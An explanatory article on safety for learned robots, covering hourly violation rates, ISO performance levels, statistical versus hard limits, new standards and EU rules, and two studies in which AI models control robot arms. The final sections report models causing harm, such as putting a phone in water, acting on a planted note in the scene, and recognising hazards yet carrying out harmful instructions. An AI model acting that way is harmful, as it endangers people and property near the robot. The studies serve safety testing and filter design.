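Suppose a robot has 1.2 violations an hour, one in 100 violations leads to contact, and one in 50 contacts causes an injury. The robot would then cause one injury about every 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of daily shifts. The contact and injury rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows them for a new robot. They also depend on the robot's speed and what it is holding.

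A larger clearance usually produces more violations, each less dangerous. A robot that violates a 1 m clearance ten times an hour may therefore be safer than one that violates a 10 cm clearance once an hour.

### What a performance level measures

Machine builders already use hourly rates in functional safety, the engineering of dependable protective controls. A typical protective control consists of a scanner that detects a person, a controller that processes the signal and a brake that stops the machine. The standard ISO 13849-1 sorts such controls into five performance levels. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, gives these ranges:

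| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

A summary on the website Certifico gives the same range for level d and shows how engineers choose a level based on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Frequent exposure to a hazard that could cause permanent injury requires level d if people have some chance of avoiding the hazard, and level e if they have hardly any.

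These rates are not directly comparable with a violation probability, because they measure failures of the control system. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls the figure the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour". Suppose a safety filter runs on a level-d computer, and the filter's conformal region misses a person who turns suddenly. The computer has run its program correctly, so the control system has not failed, but the robot may still hit the person. If a brake circuit stops working, however, that counts as a dangerous failure even if nobody is in the building.

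The hourly rate also leaves out mistakes in the program. The standard deals with these through rules for the development process, such as reviews and tests at each stage. DGUV notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for AI.

If a robot's conformal region misses someone 1.2 times an hour, upgrading its computer from level d to level e would make no noticeable difference.

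### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by operation alone that a robot has less than one violation per million hours. By the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence requires about 3 million hours without a violation. That would take one robot 342 years of continuous operation, or a thousand robots 125 days. A plan that tolerates one violation requires 4.7 million hours. Developers who retrain the policy every week would never finish the test, because each new policy has to be tested from the start.

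Even a rate of one violation per million hours allows two violations a year in a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year.

For conventional controls, engineers calculate the failure rate from the parts instead. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) explains how the level depends on the circuit's layout, the reliability of its components and the share of faults the system can detect itself. A technical report from ISO (2026) adds a more flexible calculation using Markov models, which treat the control system as moving at known rates between states such as "working" and "failed but undetected". Manufacturers can test thousands of identical relays to learn how often one fails. A neural network has no components whose failure rates can be combined in this way, so its violation rate has to come from tests of the whole network.

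### The case for bounded risk

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, June 2025) argues that developers should stop trying to prove learned robots safe in every situation. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and serious failures are so rare that most data contain none. Methods that try to cover every situation take too long to compute or restrict the robot too much. Ordinary testing is feasible, but He and colleagues reject it as a substitute because it provides no guarantee.

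They propose to prove a limit on the average risk:

expected failure rate over all situations < θ

Developers could deploy a robot once its probability of failure, θ, is acceptably low, and then keep reducing θ by learning from rare failures. One cited threshold for aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For self-driving cars, the cited threshold is a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half of the respondents in a survey would accept. The two thresholds can't be compared without knowing the period and amount of driving that the car figure covers.

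The proposal is attractive because it makes the remaining risk explicit, but it requires a model of how often each situation occurs. He and colleagues add separate allowances for errors in this model, chance variation in the sample, and differences between the robot's behaviour in tests and in use.

The allowance for the model could be far larger than θ. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is of a kind the model leaves out, such as a child crawling under the table. If nobody knows how the robot would respond, the proven limit cannot fall below one failure in 1,000 encounters, however many simulations the developers run.

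### The case for hard limits

The strongest argument for deterministic limits concerns hardware limits on a single quantity, such as torque or speed, which hold whatever the policy outputs. It does not require proof that a household robot is safe in every situation.

Such a limit does not depend on an estimate of how often people behave in a certain way. It stays valid when the developers retrain the policy, when the robot moves to another building and when people react to it. An engineer can check the limit with a measuring instrument in an afternoon. ISO 13849-1 also gives simple parts an advantage, because some of its designs require "well-tried" components and, as DGUV points out, complex components cannot qualify.

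A hard limit also protects everyone near the robot, whereas an average can stay below θ even if one person, such as the only employee who uses a wheelchair, is in danger every day.

Hard limits have drawbacks. An arm slow and weak enough to be harmless everywhere may be of little use. A distance limit depends on sensors and an assumed human walking speed. Hardware that enforces a limit can also fail, which is why it needs a performance level.

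The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a torque limit guarantees much less than the complete proof that He and colleagues call impractical. It is harder to say whether anyone knows how often dangerous situations occur well enough to trust a very small θ. The operator of a large car fleet that records every journey might. For a new humanoid in a home, the case for hard limits is currently stronger.

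### A hard limit around a statistical one

He and colleagues also propose a combined design, in which engineers prove that the robot is safe in a set of manageable situations and use statistics for the rest. If the proof covers 90% of encounters and the robot fails in one in 1,000 of the remaining encounters, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000.

Engineers can also back up a statistical envelope with a simple hard limit. Suppose an arm uses conformal regions to steer around people, and on average 1.2 times an hour a person leaves their region and comes too close. If a separate scanner and brake stop the arm whenever somebody is within the stopping distance, those misses cause stops instead of collisions.

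Suppose the scanner or brake fails dangerously once in a million hours. The predictor's next miss comes about 50 minutes after the failure on average, and nothing stops the arm. So unprotected misses happen about once in a million hours, as long as people switch the robot off after the first. A predictor with a tenth as many misses would hardly change this rate, but it would reduce the stops from 1.2 an hour to one every eight hours. Safety in this design therefore depends on the hard limit, and the statistical envelope mostly affects how smoothly the robot works.

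The drawback is that the robot can never come closer than the hard limit allows. If that limit is the full separation distance from ISO 10218, better predictions cannot shorten it. For closer work, engineers can instead limit speed and force near people so that contact is tolerable, and use the statistical envelope to make contact rare. The hard limit also needs its own sensors, because an error in a shared camera could make both layers fail.

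### Products, standards and laws

Manufacturers can now buy some of the parts for such a design. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) describes a package that the chipmaker Nvidia announced in June 2026, which includes an industrial computer, a link for sensors and safety software. Some of the software uses external cameras to extend what the robot can perceive. An inspection laboratory helps customers prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, was the first user.

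Dependable computers can reduce control system failures, and a wall camera can detect a person the robot cannot see. But each manufacturer still has to establish the violation rate of its own learned policy in its own workplace, because hardware certification does not include one.

Humanoids also need different safety rules because many of them fall over when they lose power. An industrial arm can usually cut the power and brake, but a humanoid may land on somebody. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British manufacturing association MTA, existing standards leave a gap because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, the driverless truck standard excludes robots that balance actively, and the service robot standard does not cover industry.

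The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so its requirements can still change. It covers balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not in homes. A second part will cover installing them for a particular job. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, so it would finish in mid-2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their safety cages by about April 2028, so some may start work beside people before the standard is ready.

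China's industry ministry has also proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. Manufacturers cannot yet design to these standards because they are still being planned.

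The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. There is no transition period. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the old directive covers machines placed on the market up to 19 January.

The regulation has a high-risk category for safety components and built-in safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" (Law Society of Ireland, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). Manufacturers cannot certify these themselves. An independent body must assess them (Nemko, *EU Machinery Regulation*).

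Under this wording, a learned safety filter is more likely to fall into the category than a learned policy behind a conventional filter, because the policy performs no safety function. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks it does, so it expects the category to cover most safety components that use machine learning.

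The EU has moved machinery out of the direct scope of its AI Act's high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani, two trade unionists, write in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until then, manufacturers can follow standards for the AI Act, but most of these don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

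### Harm without a collision

An envelope that limits motion does not check whether the task itself is harmful. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 real tasks in which general-purpose AI models control a robot arm. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water. An arm can do this without hitting anything, so a collision filter would allow every movement.

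Some instructions are harmful in themselves, while others become dangerous only if the robot chooses a bad route, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. In other tasks, a cat jumps into the laundry basket just as the arm is about to put a dumbbell there, or the scene contains a note with an instruction to put a power bank in water. Some tasks test memory. In one, the robot moves a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board, and the user then asks the robot to put the pan in their hands. The researchers judged the outcomes manually and also counted potential harm, such as moving a knife over somebody's hand.

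Zhu and colleagues then added a filter called LEASH, which uses a separate AI model to score the safety of the instruction, each proposed action and some steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper. LEASH blocks anything with a low score and also gives the controlling model a written safety policy. The table shows how often each model caused harm.

| Model | Simulation | Simulation with LEASH | Real arm | Real arm with LEASH |
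|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Two services built specifically for robots did a smaller set of simulated tasks. The Dream API caused no harm but safely completed only 28% of runs, while PokeBot's RoboAPI caused harm in 59% and safely completed none.

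LEASH clearly helps, and it added less than 2% to the running time of the two models on which Zhu and colleagues measured this. But 13 runs without harm are weak evidence. Even if we treat them as a random sample, they show only that the harm rate is at most 21%, with 95% confidence. The four models that caused no harm on the real arm also never completed the two tasks that involved a knife near a person, which is why they caused no harm in those tasks.

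A model can recognise a danger and still cause harm. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested twelve AI models on 91 simulated household scenes containing hazards. When asked, ten of the models each judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the models controlled a robot arm, only two refused more than 70% of the time, and the twelve together caused harm in 37% of runs. The rate was 61% for poisoning hazards, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. An arm can do this gently and without touching the baby.

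The VLAs in this test almost never refused. They caused less harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. When Chang and colleagues trained π0.5 on harmless versions of the tasks, its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%.

These harm rates are per run, on tasks that the researchers chose because they were hazardous, and nobody knows how often a household robot would face such tasks. In the RoboRisk simulations, a run took about four minutes, or 15 runs an hour. If one household task in 1,000 were as hazardous as these, a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra without LEASH would cause actual or potential harm about once every 600 hours of operation.
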